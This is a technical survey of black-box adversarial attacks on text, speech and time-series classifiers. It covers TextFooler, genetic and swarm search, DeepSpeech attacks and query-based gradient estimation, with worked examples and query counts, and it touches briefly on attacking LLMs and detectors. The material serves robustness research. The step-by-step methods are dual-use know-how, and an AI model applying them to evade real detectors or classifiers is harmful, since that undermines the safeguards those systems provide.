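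For each word, TextFooler collects up to 50 near-synonyms and keeps those with the same part of speech that leave the sentence similar in meaning, as measured by a separate language model. It queries the victim with each remaining candidate. If any flip the label, TextFooler picks the one among them that best preserves the meaning and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the confidence most and moves on to the next word.

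Jin and colleagues tested it on a bidirectional LSTM, using 1,000 texts from each dataset:

| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (short film reviews) | 20 | 80.7% | 3.1% | 14.9% | 126 |
| AG's News | 43 | 91.3% | 3.8% | 18.6% | 273 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 96.0% | 2.1% | 10.6% | 629 |
| IMDB film reviews | 215 | 89.8% | 0.3% | 5.1% | 666 |
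| Fake news | 885 | 94.0% | 16.4% | 10.1% | 3,343 |

Some of these successes are not true adversarial inputs. Human judges' labels for 100 of the altered MR reviews agreed with those for the originals 92% of the time, so the correct label may have changed for up to about 8% of them. The fake-news result, like the spam result above, also comes mostly from one class. TextFooler easily made real articles look fake, but had much more trouble making fake ones look real.

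Jin and colleagues tested the ranking by replacing it with a random order while keeping the share of changed words the same, but only on BERT, a transformer. Accuracy after the attack rose from 11.5% to 68.3% on MR and from 12.5% to 80.8% on AG's News, so most of the attack's effectiveness came from choosing the right positions.

Other greedy attacks did about as well on LSTMs. PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) first finds the most damaging synonym for every word, then ranks the replacements by that damage and the word's importance (*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, 2020). *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020) reports that PWWS cut an LSTM's accuracy on IMDB from 89.8% to 2.0% by changing 3.4% of the words.

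An earlier greedy attack by Kuleshov and colleagues (2018) was weaker even when allowed to replace many more words. In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) reran it on an LSTM and let it replace up to half the words. Accuracy fell from 93.3% to 22.8% on fake news, from 99.7% to 37.6% on spam and from 96.4% to 29.2% on Yelp.

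### The cost of long texts

TextFooler's query count grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, at two to eight queries per word. Long texts therefore become a problem when the victim limits queries. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) limited several attacks to 100 queries per text. TextFooler succeeded on 76.1% of the MR reviews that the paper's LSTM had classified correctly, but on only 7.4% of the IMDB reviews. Ranking the words in an average IMDB review takes more than 200 queries, so TextFooler usually runs out before it makes any edits.

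DeepWordBug reached 29.6% on IMDB under the same limit, and TextBugger reached 16.4%. *TextBugger* (2018) reduces the number of queries by finding the most important sentences first and ranking words only within them. A score-based attack reached 61.6% using Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past queries to choose the next one.

In *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) tried to reduce the number of queries needed for the ranking itself. One known shortcut is to remove each half of the text in turn, keep the half whose removal hurts the model's prediction more, and repeat until one word is left. In a 215-word text, this finds an influential word in about 16 queries. But it can discard a half that contains other important words, and a full attack on DistilBERT, a small transformer, needed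 484 queries on average with this method, compared with 425 for ordinary word-by-word ranking.

Belde and colleagues got better results by splitting the text into sentences, narrowing the search to a short stretch, and then testing each word in it. This lowered the count on DistilBERT to 362 at almost the same success rate. The reduction varied a lot between victim models. The count fell from 593 to 428 on GPT-2, but the method did not reduce it on Llama 3.

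### Words that matter only together

Greedy search can fail even with unlimited queries. Suppose a classifier labels "Superb acting and a brilliant script" as positive with a confidence of 0.97. Hiding either "Superb" or "brilliant" lowers this only to 0.96, because the other word is still there. Hiding "acting" lowers it to 0.93 and hiding "script" to 0.94, so replace-1 ranks those two words first. A search limited to two edits changes them and fails, although misspelling both adjectives would have lowered the confidence to 0.40.

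The head and tail scores can avoid this mistake. The head score measures "Superb" without the later word "brilliant", and the tail score measures "brilliant" without the earlier "Superb", so the combined score ranks both highly.

Edits can also combine inside the hidden state, so that two together change the result by far more than the sum of their separate effects. In the earlier example h_t = tanh(2·h_{t−1}), a state that starts at 0.01 reaches about 0.96 after ten steps. One edit that lowers the starting state by 0.008 changes the result to 0.90, but two such edits change it to −0.95 because together they push the starting state below zero.

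Lei and colleagues worked out when greedy search is safe. Let f(S) be the highest confidence in the wrong label that an attacker can reach by changing only the positions in S. The search is safe if returns diminish, which means that for any set A contained in a larger set B, and any position i outside B,

f(A ∪ {i}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {i}) − f(B).

Finding the best set of edits is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. But if f has diminishing returns, greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible f for the same number of edits.

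They prove that a recurrent network has this property if it has a single hidden unit, positive recurrent and output weights, and an activation function that increases but never gets steeper. These conditions are narrow. Tanh fails the last one because it gets steeper as its input increases towards zero, and a practical LSTM has gates and hundreds of units.

The guarantee also assumes that the search recalculates every gain after each edit. With 15 candidates for each of 200 words, that takes 3,000 queries per edit. DeepWordBug and TextFooler rank the words only once, and Liu and colleagues note that this ranking becomes less accurate as replacements change the text around each word. Their own method changes more words than the limit allows, restores the original words where the changes matter least, and repeats the process. It runs on substitute models, so queries to the victim are not a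 concern.

Lei and colleagues' remedy is to pick five words at a time and test combinations of replacements. The method uses gradients to pick the words, so it is not black-box. On a convolutional classifier, with up to 20% of words changed, it succeeded on 45% to 56% of texts, compared with 25% to 45% for greedy search. Part of this advantage arose because random noise in the classifier's output can hide the effect of a single edit. Genetic and swarm methods are black-box alternatives that keep many altered texts at once.

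### Victims in 2025 and 2026

Most recent work of this kind attacks transformers. Belde and colleagues used DistilBERT, DeBERTa, GPT-2, GPT-Neo, T5 and Llama 3, but no recurrent model. *WADBERT* (2026) uses TextFooler and similar attacks to test a BERT-based detector of malicious web requests. *SEEM* (2025) applies the same mask-or-delete scoring to retrieval models that choose tools by their written descriptions.

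An attacker cannot always get a usable score from a large language model. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) replaces the class probability in TextFooler and TextBugger with the confidence that the model states in its answer. In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue that ranking words one by one fails when a model can answer with labels outside a fixed list. They attack ChatGPT and other models using a substitute model trained on the victim's labels. Other recent attacks, such as *LBA* (2026), also use only the label.

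Liu and colleagues still test an LSTM alongside BERT and a convolutional network, but no newer recurrent design such as Mamba. In their 100-query test, DeepWordBug, TextFooler and TextBugger each succeeded more often against the LSTM than against BERT on all four datasets. On MR, TextFooler's success rate was 76.1% against the LSTM and 47.1% against BERT. Success rates now reported for transformers may therefore understate how well the same attacks work on an LSTM.

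## Genetic and swarm search

Greedy search edits a single text and never undoes an edit, so it can miss words that matter only in combination. A genetic algorithm instead keeps a population of altered texts, scores all of them, and builds the next population by combining and mutating the better ones. Particle swarm search also keeps a population, but it moves each member towards the best texts found so far. Both tend to need far more queries than greedy search, because the attacker must score every new member.

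Researchers adapted the idea to text from attacks on images, such as GenAttack. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) lists later versions for graphs and malware. Work on recurrent models has focused on text and speech.

### A genetic algorithm for text

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, introduced the version that later work on text usually takes as its baseline. It needs score-based access. Its basic operation is a mutation called Perturb, which replaces one word:

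1. Pick a position at random, favouring words with many near-synonyms and skipping common articles and prepositions.
2. Find the word's 8 nearest neighbours in an embedding space adjusted to keep synonyms close together and antonyms apart, and drop any that lie more than a set distance away.
3. Rank the remaining candidates with a language model, which estimates how well each one fits the surrounding words, and keep the best 4.
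4. Query the victim with each of the 4 and keep the one that gives the highest confidence in the target label.

The embeddings and the language model belong to the attacker, so only step 4 uses queries.

The attacker applies Perturb to the original text 60 times to create the first population. The fitness of each member is the victim's confidence in the target label. If the victim assigns that label to the fittest member, the search stops. Otherwise the fittest member passes unchanged into the next generation, and 59 children fill the other places. To make a child, the attacker draws two parents with probability proportional to their fitness, takes each word at random from one parent or the other (crossover), and applies Perturb to the result. The search fails if it has not succeeded after 20 generations. A text with more than 20% of its words changed also counts as a failure.

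### One generation on a short sentence

Suppose a classifier labels "The cast is great and the songs are lovely, but the script is simply dull" as negative, with a confidence of only 0.08 in "positive". The sentence has 15 words, so the attacker may change three. With a population of four instead of 60, and invented confidences, the first population might be:

| Member | Change | Confidence in "positive" | Chance of selection at each draw |
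|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dull → drab | 0.30 | 40% |
| 2 | great → superb | 0.20 | 27% |
| 3 | script → screenplay | 0.15 | 20% |
| 4 | songs → tunes | 0.10 | 13% |

No member has reached 0.5, so the search continues and member 1 survives unchanged. Suppose the first child has members 1 and 2 as parents. They differ at two positions, so the child has a one-in-four chance of inheriting both "superb" and "drab", and the same chance of inheriting neither, which would recreate the original sentence.

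If the child inherits both substitutions, Perturb mutates it once more. Suppose it picks "lovely" and tries replacing it with "delightful", "charming", "adorable" and "pretty", which give confidences of 0.53, 0.49, 0.44 and 0.35. It keeps "delightful", which scores highest. At the next fitness check, the label has flipped, with three words changed.

Crossover can also solve the earlier example "Superb acting and a brilliant script", where changing either adjective alone barely moves the score but changing both flips the label. Suppose each of the 60 members has one changed word, with each of the four content words changed in 15 members, and that replacing a word has the same effect as hiding it. The two adjective edits then have a fitness of 0.04 each, against 0.07 for "acting" and 0.06 for "script", so selection only slightly favours the less useful noun edits. Each child has a 1.8% chance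 of inheriting both adjective edits through crossover. The chance that at least one of 59 children does is about 66%, and mutation raises it further.

### The query ceiling

Each call to Perturb takes up to four queries, so the first population takes up to 240. Each generation then needs 60 queries to score its members and up to 59 × 4 = 236 to mutate the children. The ceiling for one text is

240 + 20 × (60 + 236) = 6,160.

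An attacker who stores the confidences measured during Perturb can skip the separate scoring, which lowers the maximum to 4,960 queries. Both figures are several times the 1,000 queries that NIST gives as a typical upper limit for recent black-box attacks. However, the maximum does not depend on the length of the text, while the number of queries needed to rank words does.

### Results on an LSTM

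Alzantot and colleagues attacked an LSTM with 128 units that averages its outputs over all time steps and classifies 90% of IMDB film reviews correctly. They sampled 1,000 reviews it had classified correctly and limited their length to 100 words. The genetic attack succeeded on 97% and changed 14.7% of the words on average. A successful attack took 43.5 seconds on one graphics card. In one review, the attack changed the label from negative (78% confidence) to positive (60%) by replacing "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" with "regarded" and "kids" with "youngsters".

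The greedy baseline succeeded on 52% and changed an average of 19% of the words. That average is just under the 20% cap, which suggests that the baseline often ran out of allowed changes. It applies Perturb repeatedly to one text and picks positions at random, whereas DeepWordBug and TextFooler rank them. The experiment therefore shows that a population beats unranked greedy search, but it did not compare a population with ranked greedy search.

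Twenty volunteers then labelled 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment. They also rated how much each altered review differed from its original, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, close to the middle of the scale, so the volunteers evidently noticed the changes, though Alzantot and colleagues call the difference small.

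In a separate experiment, the attack succeeded 70% of the time against a textual entailment model, which decides whether one sentence follows from another. The model adds up the word vectors of each sentence and passes the sums through ordinary layers. It has no hidden state, so the result is not evidence about recurrent models.

Part of the attack's strength could come from replacing the same word several times. Each replacement is close to the previous word, but the last may be far from the original. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) call this semantic drift. They found that chains of neighbouring words connect 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

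To prevent drift, they fixed the list of permitted replacements for each word of the original text and allowed only one replacement per position. This still leaves a median of 10^31 possible versions of an IMDB review. With a population of 60 and 40 generations, the genetic attack cut a bidirectional LSTM's accuracy to 6.9%, so its success does not depend on drift. The attack also worked with a different language model. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* reports that a version that used GPT-2 to filter the candidates succeeded on 98.6% of IMDB reviews against an LSTM.

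### Searching for several qualities at once

The fitness score of Alzantot and colleagues measures only the victim's response and leaves the quality of the text to the filters. Mathai, Khare and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization*, put quality into the fitness itself. Their attack, which is also score-based, gives each text three scores:

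- f1, the absolute change in the victim's confidence
- f2, the overlap with the original, counting words that stay in the same position
- f3, the similarity in meaning, as measured by a separate sentence-encoding model

Suppose text A scores (0.5, 0.8, 0.9), B scores (0.4, 0.7, 0.9) and C scores (0.7, 0.6, 0.8). A dominates B, because it is at least as good on every score and better on two. Neither A nor C dominates the other, since C fools the victim more while A stays closer to the original. NSGA-II, a standard algorithm, keeps the texts that no other text dominates, then fills the remaining places from the next-best groups. Within a group, it prefers texts whose scores differ from the others', so that the population keeps a range of trade-offs.

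The attack also uses a different crossover, which swaps everything after one chosen cut point between the two parents, so edits to neighbouring words usually stay together. A mutation either replaces a word with a near-synonym or replaces the sentence with a new version from a trained network. In the strongest setting, half the population also receives typing errors. The search runs for up to 60 generations with a population of 64.

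Mathai and colleagues compared this setting with DeepWordBug on three LSTM classifiers. One takes characters as input, one takes words, and one uses ELMo, a pre-trained language model that produces context-dependent word vectors. SST is a set of short film-review sentences.

| Dataset | LSTM | Genetic: success | Genetic: words changed | DeepWordBug: success | DeepWordBug: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
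| SST | Character | 73.7% | 1.8 | 42.3% | 5.9 |
| SST | Word | 63.5% | 2.2 | 52.2% | 5.9 |
| SST | ELMo | 59.8% | 2.4 | 37.3% | 5.9 |
| IMDB | Character | 39.5% | 11.2 | 14.7% | 19.6 |
| IMDB | Word | 42.7% | 14.5 | 24.9% | 19.8 |
| IMDB | ELMo | 27.2% | 12.2 | 14.7% | 19.7 |

The genetic attack succeeded more often while changing fewer words, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. In every row of Mathai and colleagues' results, accuracy after the attack is exactly 100% minus the success rate, even though no model was perfectly accurate before it. The success rates may therefore include texts that the models had already misclassified. The character-level LSTM misclassified 13% of IMDB reviews before any attack, so if those reviews were counted, they would account for almost all of DeepWordBug's 14.7% success rate.

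Removing typing errors from the attack lowered its success rate against the word-level LSTM from 63.5% to 47.4% on SST, below DeepWordBug's, and from 42.7% to 23.6% on IMDB. Each generation took 0.5 seconds with the synonym mutation and 3 seconds with the trained network, so a text could take up to 30 seconds or 3 minutes, respectively.

According to the paper's abstract, users could not tell original and altered texts apart 94% of the time. In the study, 34 students and researchers labeled the sentiment of both texts, and 94% gave both the same label. This is good evidence that the sentiment survived, but not that readers missed the changes. When asked about meaning, 85% judged the two texts equivalent.

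### Particle swarm search

In particle swarm search, a population of particles moves through the space of possible inputs. The search tracks the best position each particle has visited and shares the best position found so far among all particles. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) adapted this method to word substitution. Each position is a complete sentence, and its score is the victim model's confidence in the target label, so the attack needs score-based access.

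The attacker starts with 60 copies of the original text, each with one random substitution. Every word position in every particle also has a velocity v, which determines how readily the particle copies the word at that position from a better sentence. In each round, the velocity changes to

v ← ω·v + (1 − ω)·[I(own best, current) + I(overall best, current)],

where I compares the words at that position. The weight ω falls from 0.8 to 0.2 over the search, so early velocities mostly persist and later ones respond quickly to the best sentences. The particle then decides whether to move towards its own best sentence and, separately, towards the overall best. If it moves, it copies each word with probability 1/(1 + e^(−v)). Early in the search, particles mostly explore around their own best sentences, and later they gather around the overall best.

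In the published formula, I is 1 when the two words agree and −1 when they differ, which looks like a sign error. With ω at 0.8 and v at 0, a word that differs from both best sentences would get a velocity of −0.4 and a 40% chance of being replaced by a best sentence's word. Reversing the sign raises that chance to 60%, which fits the stated aim of moving towards the best sentences.

Finally, a particle may receive a random substitution, with probability 1 minus twice the share of words already changed. Heavily altered texts therefore mutate less often, and those with half their words changed do not mutate at all. The search runs for at most 20 rounds.

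Zang and colleagues also introduced HowNet as a new source of substitutes. This dictionary of English and Chinese describes each word by its sememes, or basic units of meaning. The attacker can exchange two words if a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other. On IMDB this gave about 14 substitutes per word, compared with 3 to 4 from synonym lists or from the method of Alzantot and colleagues.

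They tested combinations of word substitution methods and search algorithms on a bidirectional LSTM. They used 1,000 correctly classified texts from each dataset and rejected any result that changed more than 25% of the words. One of the datasets, SNLI, is for textual entailment and has very short sentences.

| Substitutes | Search | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings and language model | Greedy | 80.9% | 69.0% | 47.7% |
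| Embeddings and language model | Genetic | 86.9% | 67.7% | 44.4% |
| Embeddings and language model | Swarm | 96.9% | 78.5% | 50.9% |
| Synonym list | Greedy | 87.2% | 73.3% | 57.7% |
| Synonym list | Genetic | 95.5% | 73.0% | 51.4% |
| Synonym list | Swarm | 98.7% | 79.2% | 61.8% |
| Sememes | Greedy | 95.2% | 87.7% | 70.4% |
| Sememes | Swarm | 100.0% | 93.8% | 73.4% |

The table omits genetic search with sememes because the published figures for that method exactly match those for swarm search with embeddings, which is probably a copying error.

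Swarm search did best in every comparison. Genetic search beat greedy search on the long IMDB reviews but not on the shorter texts. The choice of substitute words could matter more than the choice of search. On SST-2, switching greedy search from synonyms to sememes added 14.4 percentage points, and then switching from greedy to swarm search added another 6.1.

Many of these successes probably changed the correct answer. Sememes group words by kind, so the substitutes for "pie" include "ham", "popcorn" and "chocolate". Such a swap may preserve a review's sentiment, but it changes the review's meaning. Human judges agreed with the original label on 90% of the unaltered SST-2 texts, but on only 70.5% of those altered by swarm search with sememes to fool the LSTM. Agreement was 65.5% for the original genetic attack and 72% for greedy search with synonyms, and the differences between attacks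 were not statistically significant. If the 70.5% holds for all the altered texts, the 93.8% success rate on SST-2 drops to about 66% when only valid adversarial inputs are counted.

### A genetic attack on DeepSpeech

For audio, a mutation can add a little noise to any sample, so the attacker needs no dictionary of substitutes. An early genetic attack on speech succeeded 87% of the time, but it targeted a convolutional network that recognised single words. *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues, 2018) attacked DeepSpeech, the recurrent speech recogniser that Carlini and Wagner had attacked with white-box access.

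The attack by Taori and colleagues reads DeepSpeech's scores for every character in every frame, although they describe the model as a black box. A service that returns only a transcript would not provide these scores. The attack bases a recording's fitness on the probability of the target phrase, which it calculates from the scores. Many different frame-by-frame outputs produce the same phrase, because DeepSpeech's decoder merges repeated characters and then deletes a special blank symbol, so the calculation adds up the probabilities of all these outputs.

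The search starts with copies of the original recording. In each generation, the best-scoring recordings become parents, and each child takes about half of its samples from each parent. Mutation then adds random noise, filtered to keep only frequencies above 7 kHz, where human hearing is less sensitive. The probability p of mutating a sample changes as the search goes on:

p_new = α·p_old + β / |current score − previous score|,

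where α and β are constants. When the best score stops improving, the denominator shrinks and mutations become more frequent. This helps when several changes are useful only together, since rare mutations would disappear before they could accumulate.

Once the transcript is within two character edits of the target, the attack switches from genetic search to estimating gradients from queries. At that point only a few samples still need to change, and random mutation is a poor way to find them.

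Taori and colleagues tried the attack on 100 recordings, each with a random target phrase of two common words. The transcript matched the target exactly for 22% of recordings within 1,000 generations and for 35% within 3,000, whereas Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack had always succeeded. With a population of 100, 3,000 generations would take about 300,000 queries.

Many of the failures were near misses, with an average of 2.3 wrong characters across all recordings. The reported 89% similarity between transcript and target overstates how close they were, because it divides the errors by the length of the original transcript. Measured against a ten-character target, 2.3 errors would give 77%. Taori and colleagues also made DeepSpeech easier to attack by setting it to follow only the most likely transcript at each step, instead of considering the usual 500.

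Khare, Aralikatte and Mani (2018), in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization*, used a label-only genetic attack, which needs the system's transcript but not its scores. The attack is designed to reduce the number of edits between the transcript and the target while keeping the audio acoustically similar to the original recording. Within 50 generations, DeepSpeech's transcripts went from about five or six word errors from the target to an average of 1.5 to 2.1, depending on the variant. These averages do not show how often the transcript matched the target exactly.

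Khare and colleagues also ran the attack of Taori and colleagues on the same recordings and targets. Its final transcripts were an average of 5.0 word errors from the targets, so it had made almost no progress. This is hard to reconcile with the near misses that Taori and colleagues report, though a much shorter run could explain the difference. *Adversarial Attacks on ASR Systems* (2022) reviews later work and concludes that evolutionary attacks on speech recognisers are strong but still need many queries.

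### The same search space for every algorithm

Most of these studies introduced a new search algorithm and new substitution rules together, so a higher success rate could come from either. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) separated the two by running every algorithm with the same substitutes and the same limits on grammar and meaning. The substitutes came from embeddings, HowNet and WordNet (a dictionary of synonyms), and each word could change only once. All the searches in the table below need score-based access.

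In this benchmark, "ranked greedy" hides each word once to rank the positions, as DeepWordBug does. "Full greedy" retries every substitute at every position after each edit. Beam search does the same but keeps the best eight texts instead of one. The genetic and swarm searches each use 60 members and up to 20 generations. Each cell shows the success rate against an LSTM and the average number of queries per successful attack.

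| Dataset and substitutes | Ranked greedy | Full greedy | Beam search | Genetic | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, embeddings | 49.3% / 133 | 53.0% / 682 | 53.5% / 4,516 | 51.3% / 5,212 | 54.9% / 17,647 |
| Yelp, HowNet | 95.2% / 222 | 98.2% / 2,611 | 98.6% / 13,643 | 98.3% / 7,408 | 98.8% / 34,659 |
| Yelp, WordNet | 75.8% / 204 | 80.0% / 982 | 82.3% / 6,240 | 78.5% / 7,245 | 84.4% / 17,145 |
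| MR, embeddings | 35.8% / 27 | 38.4% / 29 | 38.6% / 127 | 39.0% / 375 | 39.0% / 1,592 |
| MR, HowNet | 81.0% / 51 | 87.6% / 187 | 88.8% / 427 | 88.6% / 949 | 89.0% / 795 |
| MR, WordNet | 72.0% / 36 | 74.2% / 59 | 76.0% / 222 | 76.0% / 730 | 76.6% / 1,179 |

Some genetic averages exceed the 6,160-query ceiling because the benchmark's version tests every permitted substitute for a word, not just four.

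Genetic search was not worth the extra queries on these LSTMs. On the longer Yelp reviews, it used roughly three to eight times as many queries as full greedy search, but its success rate was lower with two of the three sets of substitutes and almost the same with the third. On the short MR reviews, its success rate was 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points higher than greedy search's, but it used 5 to 13 times as many queries. It beat beam search in only one of the six LSTM tests, by 0.4 points, or two texts out of 500.

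On texts that every algorithm could attack, genetic search also changed more words than full greedy search in all six LSTM tests, although Alzantot and colleagues had given smaller changes as an advantage of using a population. With WordNet substitutes on Yelp, for example, genetic search changed 6.4% of the words, compared with 4.6% for full greedy search and 8.0% for swarm search.

Swarm search had the highest success rate in every row, although it tied with genetic search in one. Its largest gain over full greedy search was 4.4 points, on Yelp with WordNet substitutes. On 1,000 reviews, it would succeed on 844 instead of 800. The queries spent on successful attacks alone would rise from about 0.8 million to 14.5 million, or roughly 311,000 more for each additional success. An attacker could use fewer queries by trying greedy search first and running swarm search only on the reviews where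 greedy search fails.

Yoo and colleagues also tested the searches with query budgets of up to 20,000 per text on Yelp and 3,000 on MR. Against BERT, ranked greedy search did best at small budgets on both datasets. Full greedy and beam search overtook it as the budget grew, while the genetic and swarm searches lagged behind. The average query counts suggest a similar order for LSTMs.

A more intensive search also has less room to improve on a simpler one when the target is an LSTM. On Yelp with WordNet substitutes, ranked greedy search already succeeded on 75.8% of reviews against the LSTM, compared with 55.3% against BERT. Swarm search raised the success rate by 8.6 points against the LSTM and by 19.6 points against BERT.

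These results suggest that the combinations greedy search misses, like "Superb" and "brilliant", are fairly uncommon under strict substitution rules. Besides population-based search, Bayesian optimisation can find them. *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (Lee, Moon et al., 2022) uses it to re-estimate which positions matter as the search proceeds. On text and protein classifiers, its attack succeeded more often than earlier methods while using fewer queries and changing less of the input.

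## Estimating gradients from queries and locating influential time steps

Sensor readings and audio samples are real numbers, so an attacker can change one value slightly and measure how much the victim model's score changes. Dividing the change in score by the change in the value approximates the slope of the score with respect to that value. The slopes for all the values form the gradient, which lets the attacker take the same steps as FGSM or PGD without seeing the model's parameters, though the method requires score-based access.

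### One value at a time

Let f(x) be a number that the attacker wants to lower, such as the victim's confidence in the correct label. Two queries give the slope with respect to x_i:

slope_i ≈ [f(x + η·e_i) − f(x − η·e_i)] / 2η.

Here η is a small step, and e_i is 1 at position i and 0 everywhere else. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used such estimates to attack image classifiers. One of these classifiers takes 268,203 input values, so estimating the full gradient once would require 536,406 queries. ZOO therefore estimates the slopes for one value or a small batch at a time and adjusts those values immediately.

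Time series are usually smaller, but estimating their gradients still takes many queries. A recording from three sensors over 315 time steps has 945 values and needs 1,890 queries per gradient, two for each value. If the attacker compares each altered series with the original instead of with a second altered series, the number falls to 946.

### Random directions

A cheaper method changes every value at once. The attacker draws a random direction v, measures the slope along it, and multiplies the result by v to get an estimate for every value:

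estimate = v · [f(x + η·v) − f(x − η·v)] / 2η.

In the toy alarm from earlier, the final state is h_3 = 0.25·x_1 − 0.5·x_2 + x_3, so the true slopes are 0.25, −0.5 and 1. Suppose the alarm returns h_3 as its score, and each entry of v is +1 or −1. Reversing a direction gives the same estimate, which leaves four different cases:

| Direction v | Slope along v | Estimate for x_1 | Estimate for x_2 | Estimate for x_3 |
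|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1, +1) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| (+1, +1, −1) | −1.25 | −1.25 | −1.25 | 1.25 |
| (+1, −1, +1) | 1.75 | 1.75 | −1.75 | 1.75 |
| (+1, −1, −1) | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average | | 0.25 | −0.5 | 1 |

Three of the four estimates have at least one wrong sign, but their average is exactly right. In each estimate, the value for one reading includes contributions from the slopes of the other readings, and these errors cancel when averaged over many directions.

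Averaging out the errors takes more random directions when there are many values. If 945 values all have slopes of the same size, 100 random directions leave noise about three times as large as the slopes, and the estimates have the right sign for only about 63% of the values. That may still be enough for an attack, because moving every value by the same amount in its estimated direction achieves about a quarter of the effect that the exact signs would. The estimates are much better when only a few values matter. If only 20 of the 945 values have any effect, the same 100 directions give the right sign for about 99% of those 20, because the other values add no noise.

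Three well-known attacks use this idea, all originally tested on image classifiers. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) uses natural evolution strategies (NES), which draws v from a normal distribution and tries each direction together with its opposite. The attack averages the estimates and takes a PGD step using the signs of the result. A budget of 10,000 queries, at 100 queries per estimate, allows 100 steps. The targeted attack succeeded on 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries.

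*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) used SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), an optimisation method from 1992. SPSA draws each entry of v as +1 or −1, as in the table, but its formula divides by the entries instead of multiplying by them. The result is the same for +1 and −1, but a normal distribution would sometimes produce entries close to zero, and dividing by those would give enormous estimates.

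*AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) draws directions of length 1. It uses one direction per step until the attack first succeeds, then averages over several to make the change to the input smaller. It also estimates fewer slopes by searching over a small set of numbers that a decoder expands into a full-sized change. On three image datasets, it needed at least 93% fewer queries than ZOO on average.

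### SimBA

SimBA (Simple Black-box Attack) tests random changes to the input instead of estimating a gradient. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) pick a direction at random and add a step of size ε along it. They keep the change if the model's confidence in the correct label falls. Otherwise they try subtracting the step, and if that fails too, they discard the direction. They never use a direction twice.

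Suppose an attacker runs SimBA on the toy alarm with ε = 0.1 and changes one reading at a time. The original readings (0.4, 0.6, 0.3) give a final state of 0.1.

1. Raising x_2 lowers the state to 0.05, so the attacker keeps the change.
2. Raising x_1 increases the state to 0.075. Lowering x_1 instead brings it down to 0.025.
3. Raising x_3 increases the state to 0.125. Lowering x_3 brings it down to −0.075, and the alarm stays silent.

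The attack takes six queries, including one for the original readings, and ends at (0.3, 0.7, 0.2), the same input that FGSM produced.

The directions all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so T steps can change the input by at most √T·ε in the Euclidean norm. With ε = 0.2, a hundred steps change it by at most 2. Guo and colleagues report 1.4 to 1.5 queries per step. On ImageNet, the median untargeted attack took 944 queries when each direction changed one colour of one pixel, and 582 when each direction was a smooth wave across the image.

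SimBA keeps any change that helps, even slightly. On a recurrent model that damps early changes, it can therefore waste many queries and much of the permitted change on readings that barely affect the output.

### Tree search for influential steps

An attacker can avoid this waste by finding the influential time steps first. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification*, developed a targeted attack called BlackTreeS for this purpose. It also needs score-based access, from which it computes the loss for the chosen wrong label. Each round works as follows:

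1. Divide the series into four regions. Raise all the values in one region by a small step η, record how much the loss changes, and repeat for the other regions. A region's score is the size of that change divided by η.
2. Keep the K regions with the highest scores, divide each into four, and score the smaller regions in the same way. Continue until every region is a single time step.
3. At the K steps that remain, estimate the slope for each value separately.
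4. Clip each slope to between −ε and ε, multiply it by a step size α, and change the value by the result.

The published update adds this amount, which would raise the loss for the chosen label. To make the model output that label, the attack has to subtract the amount, so this is probably a sign error.

The attack stops when the victim model returns the chosen label, when the slopes are so small that no position seems to matter, or when it has changed more than a set number of positions. Otherwise it runs the search again on the altered series. In the experiments, K was 20 and the limit was 100.

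Ding and colleagues limit the number of changed positions because they also want to evade a detector that reacts to the overall size of a change. Changing only a few positions allows a larger change at each. When they instead allowed changes at every position but kept them small enough in the Euclidean norm, the success rate on one dataset fell from 48.7% to 18.5%.

### What the tree saves

For T time steps and D branches, Ding and colleagues give the cost of a search as being on the order of K·D·log_D(T) queries. With 315 steps, four branches and 20 positions, that is

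20 × 4 × log_4(315) ≈ 330,

compared with 945 for testing every value. A level-by-level count comes out lower, because there are few regions to test at first. The first four levels take 4, 16, 64 and 80 queries. Separating the last pairs of neighbouring steps takes up to 40 more, for a total of about 200. The slopes for three sensors at 20 steps then add 60 queries.

Computing a region score changes the values of all three sensors together, and an attacker could test each of the 315 time steps in the same way with 315 queries. The tree search needs about a third fewer queries than that. The saving is larger for longer series, and for 10,000 steps the formula gives about 530 queries instead of 10,000. An attack that changes all 100 permitted positions needs at least five rounds, or roughly 1,300 to 2,000 queries on a series of 315 steps.

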